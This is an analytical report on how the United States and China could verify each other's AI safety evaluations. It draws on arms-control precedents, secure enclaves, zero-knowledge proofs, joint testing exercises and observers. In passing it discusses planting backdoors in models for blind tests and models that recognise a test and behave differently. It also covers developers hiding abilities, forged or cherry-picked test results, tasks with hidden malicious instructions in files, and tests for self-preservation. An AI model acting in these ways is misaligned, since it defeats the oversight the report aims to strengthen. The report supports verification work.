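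Before the experiment, in May 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had found that earlier Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The experiment did not prove that those tests had been legal, but it added a measurement that sceptical officials had helped to make. In 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed both on-site and seismic measurements of large tests, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they had signed it.

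On the day of the Soviet explosion, the White House called CORRTEX "our preferred method" and argued that Moscow should accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Yet the experiment also strengthened the case for seismic monitoring, which the Soviet side favoured. One explosion calibrates only one spot, however, and a correction that was right for one borehole could be wrong for another a few kilometres away. Loughran (1989) reports that the relation between two kinds of seismic magnitude varied across the Shagan area, the part of Semipalatinsk where the test took place.

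Calibrating large explosions did little to help with small ones. Ringdal (1989) noted that no seismic method could reliably distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one of similar size. That problem still causes disputes. The United States alleges that China has resumed nuclear testing, and officials from the two countries met quietly to discuss it in 2026. On 30 September, American scientists set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of low-yield tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The explosion mimicked a "decoupled" test, in which a large cavity muffles the signal (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

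American and Chinese evaluators could run a cheap version of the 1988 experiment by testing the same open-weight model together. Each side would use its own methods while the other watched, and the gap between their scores would help them interpret later disagreements. But just as the seismic correction varied across the Shagan test site, the gap would vary from model to model, because some models' scores depend more than others' on the software around them.

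A deeper difficulty is that AI danger has no standard unit like the kiloton. The energy an explosion releases doesn't depend on the instrument used to measure it, so the Americans could check an estimate made from far away against a measurement from a cable beside the bomb. For an AI model, two governments could at best agree on an outcome close to the harm they fear, such as the model breaking into a well-defended network, and check whether their simpler tests predict it.

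### Laboratories that have to pass blind tests

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention, tests laboratories before trusting their analysis, rather than relying on their reputations. It sends them samples containing traces of chemicals that they have 15 days to identify. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails. Only laboratories with a run of good results become "designated laboratories", and they have to keep passing to stay on the list. American, Russian and Chinese laboratories have all qualified.

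When inspectors collect a suspicious sample, they split it and send sealed portions to at least two designated laboratories. They add control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without telling the laboratories which is which. If two laboratories in different countries find the same substance in the real sample and get the controls right, contamination or national bias is unlikely to explain the finding.

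In 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, Britain said the poison was a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union and asked the OPCW to check. Designated laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity. Russia's foreign minister then said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that the BZ ingredient came from a control sample it had prepared itself, and it could support this with its records of what it had put in each sample. The tests could not establish who had carried out the poisoning, and Russia continued to deny responsibility.

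AI evaluators could take similar tests. An organiser would train a hidden ability or backdoor into some models and leave others clean, then ask each evaluator to tell them apart. With 20 models, half of them altered, an evaluator guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The results would give a government evidence of a rival evaluator's skill without relying on either side's secret models. Laboratories in third countries could take the same tests.

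Splitting a sample is easier with AI than with chemicals, since copies of a model file are identical and a hash can confirm this. But sharing a copy of an unreleased model gives a foreign laboratory the whole product, while a sealed portion of a nerve agent is of little use to it. The method therefore suits open-weight models best. A good record of finding planted backdoors would also be weak evidence that a laboratory could find kinds the organiser had not thought of.

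### Declarations that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual declarations, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They later added past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Nobody verifies the declarations, and for many years fewer than half of the members submitted one.

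The Soviet Union took part in the data exchanges while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, much of which was inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Soviet declarations contained only what officials were willing to disclose to other governments. A senior Biopreparat scientist's defection in 1989 began to expose the deception, and Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

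The 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people, shows how convincing a rival's medical evidence can be. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors presented case histories to American audiences, where some listeners found the explanation plausible. Once an American-led team could work in the city in the 1990s, it mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The earlier account described real deaths but lacked the location evidence that pointed to the laboratory. A rival's AI evaluators might similarly present genuine transcripts but leave out the attempts in which the model did something alarming.

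Inspectors can also fail if they look only where a government invites them. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked nuclear material at sites states had declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Governments then gave the agency wider powers, but Baker concludes that it still depends on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites.

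If a government reported accurate results for every model on an agreed list, its rival would learn nothing about models missing from the list. A model is also far easier to hide than a uranium plant, because it gives off no particles and fits on a drive. But training one takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide.

### Showing enough without showing too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to reassure a rival but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection, and that sometimes no arrangement can do both. Soviet leaders refused inspections in the arms talks of the early 1970s because they feared espionage, so the first agreements relied on satellites.

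Later negotiators narrowed what inspectors could see. At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, American monitors lived nearby and checked what came out of the gates, but could not go in. Under New START, the hosts put soft covers over the warheads before inspectors counted them. The covers had to be pliable enough that nobody could hide an extra warhead underneath. If the hosts said one of the covered shapes was a decoy, inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that it wasn't nuclear. Both sides examined the detectors to make sure they would not pick up design secrets from nearby warheads.

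With an information barrier, a detector takes a full measurement of a warhead, including data that would reveal its design, and a sealed computer compares the result with limits that both sides have agreed on. The inspectors see only a green or red light. The hosts worry that the device might secretly record data, and the inspectors worry that it might show green whatever is inside. One answer is for the two sides to build several identical devices together, then choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Laboratories in several countries have built prototype information barriers.

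Enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. If a score lies between 0 and 100 and a rival can keep asking whether it is above a number the rival picks, seven answers narrow it to a range of less than one point. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on the thresholds and the number of questions.

For AI, an information barrier could run one side's secret test on the other side's secret model and report only whether the score was above a limit. Researchers have proposed cryptographic versions. But an AI model, unlike a warhead, can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A pass also would not show whether the test was any good, so the rival would first need to choose or examine the questions, tools and number of attempts. Under the simpler Votkinsk approach, monitors could use a hash to confirm that the model leaving the company is the one that passed,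 without reading the file.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, concluded in 2023 that there was reason for "qualified optimism". His conclusion covers only agreements about training AI on thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms in the chips to help verify compliance. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. That preparation includes developing secure, private ways to inspect the hardware and setting up a limited first system that governments can strengthen later.

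His main evidence is that the strongest system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. He acknowledges that few states have tried to cheat on a large scale under those systems, so they are partly untested. He also lists differences that matter for AI. Inspectors can detect stray uranium particles, but AI leaves no such trace, and nuclear treaties offer no precedent for checking how someone used a piece of software.

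Researchers have since disagreed about what can fill that gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. This is true of many claims, but a rival is more likely to refuse extra access than anything else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies three obstacles to an international inspection agency: general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to chip export controls, and Western fears of Chinese espionage.

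*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more sceptical about the science, arguing that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has nothing equivalent for detecting harm in advance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues partly agree. They think states could eventually prove that a model scored below an agreed limit, but that someone would still have to show that such a score meant the model was safe enough. They also expect that people could get round the hardware methods until research improves them, whereas interviews and whistleblower protection could begin sooner.

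These positions are compatible, because proving which model a rival tested is a different problem from knowing what its score means. Nuclear experience helps much more with the first. But the two superpowers took 14 years after signing the test ban to measure an explosion together. The rock at Semipalatinsk stayed the same over that time, whereas GLM-5.2 had a successor within about two months. A joint calibration of AI tests would therefore have to use procedures that the two governments could repeat for each new model without negotiating again.

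## Technical proof that a test was run as reported

Before relying on an information barrier's yes-or-no answer about a model's score, a rival government would want proof that the result came from running a specific model on specific questions and grading its answers with a specific program. It would also want proof that customers now use that same model.

Any part of that claim could be false. A developer could submit a weaker model or replace the model the day after the test, and an evaluator could change the questions or the grading. Two technologies can prove much of the claim. One is secure hardware, in which a chip signs a record of what it ran. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a reader check a computation mathematically without seeing its secret inputs.

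| Part of the claim | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| This model | The chip hashes the weights | The proof refers to a published commitment to the weights |
| These questions | The chip hashes them, and the developer never sees them | The proof covers them, but the developer sees them |
| This scoring program | The chip hashes it, unless people do the grading | Needs a separate proof, or readers regrade the answers |
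| This result | The chip signs it together with the hashes | Readers work it out from the proved answers |
| The model now in use | The chip signs each reply to a customer | The company proves some or all of its replies |

### An evaluation inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory with keys that even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip loads software, it can sign a hash of that software, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone can use the certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed it.

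Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave without showing each other their secrets:

1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented computer. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Each side asks the chip for an attestation and includes a fresh random number in the request, so that nobody can answer with an old one. It then compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
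3. If they match, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends the encrypted questions and the test code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out. A program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

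The hashes in the second step are of little use unless each side knows what software they represent. The software's source code should be public and always compile to the same file, so that a suspicious government can rebuild it and get the same hash. The software must also lack ordinary features such as remote login, which would let an administrator change the program after the chip had signed its hash. The chip maker's firmware remains secret, so both sides have to trust it.

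### Tests by evaluators who never saw the weights

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested a small proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in this way. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, used unreleased prompts on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a state evaluator, used its own prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software that coordinated the tests, reported in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses.

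The Singapore test is the closest precedent for a test between rivals, since a foreign state evaluator examined a company's closed model without either side revealing its secrets. But it required considerable trust in Google. An enclave's guarantee holds unless the computer's owner colludes with the chip maker, and in this pilot Google owned both the computer and the model under test, and ran the service that signed and verified the attestations.

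Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and other gaps. Part of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted a set-up in which nobody outside Google could inspect everything. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so the chip's proof covered how the model produced the answers but not how they were graded. The pilot also used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. The team's next step is to build a secure cluster of that kind.

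Computing time is a minor obstacle, since enclaves on such chips slow the work by less than 5%. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal in which UK AISI and Anthropic staff used an old public model and five rows of public data in place of real secrets. The session took 28 minutes, of which computing took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Two rival governments would need far longer to agree, since the participants in the rehearsal were all on the same call and had nothing confidential at stake.

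CAISI is looking into the same methods. In March 2026 it signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, for reasons that include national security, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). The partners will use PySyft, the software from the Google pilot, and the findings are to inform voluntary standards and advice on measurement. The announcement names no developer or model and does not mention foreign evaluators. By early December, NIST had listed no results from the agreement among the centre's updates.

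### Proofs that need no trusted chip

To make a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the model on its own computers and produces a file showing that the committed weights gave a particular answer to a particular question. Chinese officials could check an American company's proof on a Chinese computer, and vice versa, without trusting the hardware that produced it.

A simple example shows how someone can check a large computation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a developer says that grids *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, multiply to give *C*. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes *n*³ steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

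*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This check takes about 3*n*² steps. For *n* = 5,000, that is 75 million steps, compared with 125 billion to redo the multiplication directly. If the arithmetic uses *p* possible values, where *p* is prime, and *C* contains even one error, the chance that the check misses it is at most 1/*p*. In this example, the checker still has to see the grids. Full proof systems use related random checks on committed numbers. They also cover the model's other operations and mask the values they reveal, so that readers learn nothing about the weights.

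The largest model in recent work is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses 16 billion for each token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, handles Maverick at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip while hiding the weights. Solberg built a competing system but credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and with protecting the weights.

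FlashProve has gaps that matter for safety tests. It works on passages of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof confirms only the token that follows. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. It also accepts a shortened reply as complete, so a developer could cut off an answer just before the dangerous part.

Solberg's system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices made in generating it. On one graphics chip, proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable doesn't mask the values it reveals, so about 20,000 proofs would expose the weights. It therefore suits open-weight models, which a rival with enough hardware could instead test again.

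### What a proved test would cost

A test with 500 short questions, each using 1,000 tokens, would take Sable about three hours and cost $8 if the cost per token stayed the same. Repeated runs of CAISI's hacking challenges could use 61 million tokens, which would take one chip about 16 days and cost nearly $1,000. A government could easily afford that, but the actual cost would be higher because long attempts need more computation per token and can exceed the 16,384 tokens that Solberg tested.

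In a hacking test, the model sends commands to a practice network, and the network's responses affect what the model does next. A proof of the model's outputs doesn't show that the network behaved as the evaluator described. An enclave could also attest to the network's software, but the whole practice network would have to fit inside it.

Checks can require less computation if the two sides accept less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with an earlier system that needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters. The new method commits to a record of the run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only a few randomly chosen paths through it. Even if each check had only a 5% chance of exposing a false run, checking every answer in a 100-question test would give a 99.4% chance of catching a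 developer who faked them all.

Even if zero-knowledge proofs become faster, the developer will still see the evaluator's questions, because the developer has to run the model on them. The proofs therefore suit questions that the evaluator is ready to give up after one use. For questions that have to stay secret, the evaluator needs a secure enclave or a copy of the model's weights.

### Linking the tested model to the one in use

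A developer could put a harmless model through an honest test and then sell a different one. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system to prevent this. During the test, an enclave signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a permanent public log. To serve customers, the company must use another enclave, which loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score.

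Schnabl and colleagues built the part that runs the tests, using a compressed eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In Amazon enclaves, which run on ordinary processors, the model produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but their price table implies about 48 times ($5.80 against $0.12 for 100,000 tokens). The lower figure matches the cost of using the processor without an enclave. They expect much lower costs on graphics chips with built-in enclaves.

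The design also lets a company test a compressed model and sell the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. A rival should be wary of that option. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the full one 58.9%, though some of the gap may come from a difference in how much text each could handle. If there were a similar gap on a hacking test, the compressed model's score would understate the danger of the model on sale.

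Sable's proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. That version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a sample of text. A company that proved test results for the whole-number version would have to sell that version too for the proof to cover its product. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) offers a way to prove replies from a commercial service without changing how the company runs its model. The proofs keep the weights and the company's hidden instructions secret, and an ordinary processor can check one in about 10 milliseconds.

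A company could publish a cryptographic commitment for each reply and prove only those that a rival later picks at random. If it had used a different model for one reply in ten, 44 random checks would have a 99% chance of catching it. The checks would have to include replies to ordinary customers, since a company might treat a known inspector's questions differently.

Companies already have their own reason to build such systems, because the same hardware can protect model weights from theft. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design in June 2025 in which a server releases the keys only after a computer proves that it started with the right software. The two companies called the design an early sketch.

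These proofs don't show what else a company is running. An American developer could prove that every public reply came from the tested model while giving the Pentagon a stronger model, and a Chinese developer could do the same for its own military. Each update to the model also changes its hash, so the company would need either a new test or an agreed rule about which changes are too small to require one.

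### Chips that neither side trusts

All the enclaves in these trials ran on chips or cloud systems from American companies. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that Washington might compel a manufacturer to certify a false key, and American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Whoever owns the building where a chip is kept can also take the chip apart. Nvidia's white paper on the H100's protection, as quoted by noze, lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" among the threats the protection does not cover. A state's intelligence service could mount such an attack, extract the signing key from one chip, and use it to forge test results.

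In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how two hostile blocs could come to trust the same security hardware. The blocs could review an existing design together, though a weakness planted early can be very hard to find later. They could design a new chip jointly and make each side justify every choice. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own security processor to the same specification. The device would contain both processors and lock itself whenever their outputs differed, so neither bloc could use a secret flaw in its own processor unless the other's had one too.

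Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every thousand finished devices in detail, which would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored devices. This would be useful against a country that needed many doctored devices to train a secret model. But one might be enough to forge a test result, and the same sampling would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it.

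Guarding a few computers for safety tests may be easier than making every chip trustworthy. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Each government could bring some of the equipment and keep its own guards beside it, so that neither could open a machine unobserved. The developer would still have to send its model's weights there, and might refuse.

Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same test on several kinds of secure hardware, so that each side can rely on the result from the hardware it trusts. Forging the same result on every system would be much harder than forging it on one. But each added system receives a copy of the model and the test questions, so a flaw in any one system would expose both.

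### Honest runs of bad tests

An enclave can prove that a test was run as reported, but not that the test was good. If an evaluator asks forty trivial questions, allows one attempt at each and provides no tools, the test is worthless, but the chip will still sign an accurate record of it. The record establishes the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. If the evaluator lets the rival read the test program, the rival can judge how thorough the test was, and the evaluator cannot later exaggerate its thoroughness.

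Both sides could also agree on the program before the run, with each contributing questions and elicitation methods. Each side could black out its most sensitive methods to protect them, but the other side would then have to trust that those methods are good.

Better access inside the enclave would also help. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would let evaluators study a model's internal signals without seeing its weights, and a filter to limit how much information leaves. It concludes that the secure hardware is ready for production but the interface still has to be built and tested. In principle, an evaluator could also retrain the model inside the enclave to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden, then erase the retrained copy.

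An evaluator could still run an attested test ten times and publish only the result it preferred. A public log helps if it includes every run, but whoever hosts the enclave can shut it down before it outputs a result. The two sides could solve most of this problem by logging each run before it starts, as with pre-registration, and sending the result to both at the same time.

### How much of this is ready

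Scher and Thiergart treat checking a rival's evaluations as one of three main goals for an international agreement, alongside locating AI chips and detecting large training runs. They expected minimal versions of secure evaluation to become available soon, and the Google pilot has since confirmed this. But they doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and they warn that even if the hardware works, the science of evaluation may be too immature to verify many important properties of a model.

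According to the survey, the vast majority of the methods it covers still need years of research. Its most specific estimate is for a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what the chip does. It estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Physical inspections of data centres could start immediately if governments allowed them.

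Baker and colleagues describe six separate ways to verify compliance with rules on AI, so that an agreement would not depend on any single one:

| Method | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Some versions are common, but they have serious security problems and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips, but need new designs and analysis methods |
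| Sensors that measure power use, with partial reruns of the work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use, though effectiveness is unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Simple and have precedents, but depend on catching lies |
| National intelligence | In use already, but hard for third parties to check |

The scheme's summary lists research tasks but gives no dates. The scheme is designed for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, whereas a safety test can run on a handful for a few days. Sensors that measure a data centre's total computing would probably not detect a private rehearsal, or a second test with a less welcome result. The people who ran these tests would know about them, so a rival may learn more about this kind of cheating from interviews and whistleblower programmes than from the hardware.

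## Joint protocols, observers and testers from third countries

A chip can sign an accurate record of a bad test, so rival governments also need people who agree on what a good test is and can tell when a host has rehearsed for the test. The two governments could write the test together, send observers to each other's laboratories, or ask a third country to do the testing.

| Arrangement | What each side has to reveal | What it corrects | How someone could game it |
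|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocol | Its tasks, settings and grading rules | One-sided choices in test design | Training a model on the agreed tasks, or bargaining the hard ones away |
| Observers | The model's identity, the logs and its own working methods | Swapped models and missing runs | Rehearsing before the visit |
| Third-country tester | A model, to the tester but not to the rival | National bias in running and grading the test | Choosing a friendly tester, or putting pressure on a neutral one |

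### Joint tests without China or the United States

Most experience with shared protocols comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It published three joint tests between late 2024 and July 2025. In the pilot, the network ran a model on two software platforms, the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company), and discussed how differences in method had affected the results. The next exercise examined whether safeguards hold up across languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

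China was not a founding member of the network in 2024, and there is no public sign that it has joined since. No Chinese institute took part in the second or third exercise. The United States, a founding member, also missed both, although the third used hacking-test software that CAISI had published. The network therefore shows how friendly governments work together on a test, which should be easier for them than for rivals.

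*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin. Some tasks were plainly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file contained hidden malicious instructions, or the wording was so vague that the agent might send private data to the wrong person. Human graders and two other AI models judged each run.

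The closed model behaved safely in 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the open one in 14–35%. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished the task.

A good score could also be misleading. The open model's leak rate was 8 percentage points lower in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team that studied the Farsi runs attributed this to the model often failing to use the tools it needed to do harm. The team therefore expects the model to become less safe in Farsi as it improves.

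The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. Since no Chinese institute took part, it is unknown whether graders in China would have agreed with the judges or with the study's human graders. It would be useful, and easy, for the two rivals to find out.

The exercise is weaker evidence of whether separate laboratories would get the same results, because Singapore ran the main tests and sent the records to the other institutes for grading. It also ran each task only once per model and language. The closed model's overall scores in English and Farsi, 57% and 47%, differ by about 1.7 standard errors on the usual formula, so chance could explain the gap.

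### Shared settings and shared mistakes

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking part of the exercise on two open models, labelled E and F. The models attempted 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, another public set of hacking challenges, ten times each. The institutes started from a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time.

Most changes mattered less than the institutes expected. Rewording the instructions, removing a single tool, or doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt had no significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was the exception among the settings. As the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, while Model F was largely unaffected. The report's closing summary swaps the two models, so anyone relying on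 it would adjust the temperature of the wrong model.

The number of attempts per task also mattered. Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% of the Intercode tasks, and Model E did so on 49%. An institute that allowed only one attempt per task could easily have got different results if it had repeated the test a day later.

Faults in a shared protocol also affect everyone who uses it. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten times, probably because the practice computer could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. A search for error messages found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. If American and Chinese evaluators had both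 used these tasks, they would have agreed on scores that were too low.

Rivals could also weaken a protocol on purpose. Each government has companies it would like to see pass, so both might willingly drop a task on which all their models do badly. The network also withholds the names of the models it tested, much as CAICT does, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests on Model E.

### What observers would have to see

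Observers can check things that a protocol only promises. To vouch for a result, they would need to see at least the following:

- **The model's identity.** They can settle this with a hash of the model file.
- **Every setting.** Temperature alone cost Model E two-fifths of its score, so a host that wanted its own country's model to look harmless could simply turn it up.
- **Full logs.** A failure can mean that the model refused, gave up or ran out of tokens. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. A total score hides the difference.
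- **Failed and cancelled runs.** A host could throw out inconvenient successes as "technical errors", or keep real technical errors to pull the score down.

No observer could watch all of this live. The common set-up alone involved two models making ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, or 2,380 runs. Observers could instead check a random sample of logs. If the host had altered 5% of the logs, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered log. Observers would still have to recognise it, perhaps by rerunning the task several times to see whether the logged behaviour was typical.

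By staging a visit, the host could hide most of what happened earlier. It might have tried twenty set-ups in private and chosen the one that elicited the least from the model. It might have left a worrying kind of attack off the programme, or kept away the member of staff most likely to mention it. Observers can limit this by bringing some of their own tasks, choosing the order of the runs on the day, and insisting that the host register its plan before they arrive. They should also be free to talk to junior staff without a manager present, though in either country those staff might be afraid to answer.

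The host also takes a risk, because observers learn its methods for getting the best performance out of a model. The two sides could let observers read everything on site but take home only the hashes, the scores and an agreed form listing any irregularities.

### How two competitors bargained over access

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried something similar as companies, testing each other's public models in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* recounts that Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things, and that the companies' reports described flaws in both sides' models.

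The same year, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, which forbid using the model to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that it was only measuring progress and that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*. Even when two companies are in the same country, one can see the other's safety tests as competitive research.

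In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's AI. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September, and Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarises the terms. Each company would have used the other's commercial models through the ordinary API. The terms excluded unreleased models, and both companies promised not to keep the other's data.

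Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage and then ended for undisclosed reasons. Ehsan suspects that the companies worried about distillation, trade secrets and liability. He quotes Elon Musk, who has proposed something similar, as saying that liability "would be enormous" for a company that released a model after a competitor had warned about it. These motives are plausible, but no one involved has confirmed them.

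The terms are more informative than the guesses. These two companies share a legal system and a language, and had already tested each other once. Even so, they negotiated only over the lowest level of access, which any paying customer has, and did not sign an agreement. Two governments that began by demanding access to unreleased models would probably fail to reach one.

If the promise not to keep data covered the models' answers, neither company could have saved the logs that a third party would need to check a disputed finding. Governments could avoid this problem by leaving the logs with someone both sides accept. Anthropic and OpenAI may have had a similar idea, since The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they and Google were discussing a standards body for the industry.

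### Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United Nations

A tester from a third country needs skill, computers, access to models from both sides, and enough independence to publish what it finds.

Computing power is the easiest of these to obtain. A trillion-parameter model of about a terabyte fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so it could run on two ordinary eight-chip servers, which a small country can afford. Long hacking tests with many attempts cost more, but a tester can rent the extra chips if the model is public and the tasks are not secret.

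**Singapore** has a good record as an organiser. Its institute ran the fraud tests in nine languages and has tested a closed Google model inside a secure enclave. But in the network's exercise it left the hacking tests to the UK, so it might need outside help with the tests that worry Washington and Beijing most. It has no public record of similar access to an unreleased or closed Chinese model. Singapore trades heavily with both countries and has a strong interest in not offending either, which makes it independent of each but could make it reluctant to publish an alarming result.

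**The United Kingdom** probably has the most technical skill of the three. UK AISI led the network's hacking tests and has assessed several Chinese models. American developers have let it test models before release, but it gets no such access in China. Its access to American models is less secure than it looks, because the June 2026 order against Anthropic made no exception for allies.

**The United Nations** has the widest membership but is the least able to test AI models, because no UN body has a laboratory for them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a UN advisory brief, argues that developers' own reports cannot replace outside verification. A UN body could still do for AI what the OPCW does for chemical samples, by choosing qualified laboratories, sending them the same model and publishing their findings together. The United States and China are the two largest contributors to the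 UN budget, so such a body would depend on both, which is at least more balanced than depending on one.

Third countries also have their own reason to get involved. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out that a cyber incident caused by AI could spread through third countries and shared software before either superpower contained it.

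### Whether an ally can count as neutral

Chinese officials have good reason not to treat UK AISI as neutral. Britain is a close military and intelligence partner of the United States, and UK AISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. But some findings can be credible without a neutral tester. When UK AISI warns about an American model, as it did in its report on Mythos 5, the warning goes against Britain's apparent interest, so Beijing can give it close to full weight. Beijing should discount British findings that an American model is safe or that a Chinese model is dangerous.

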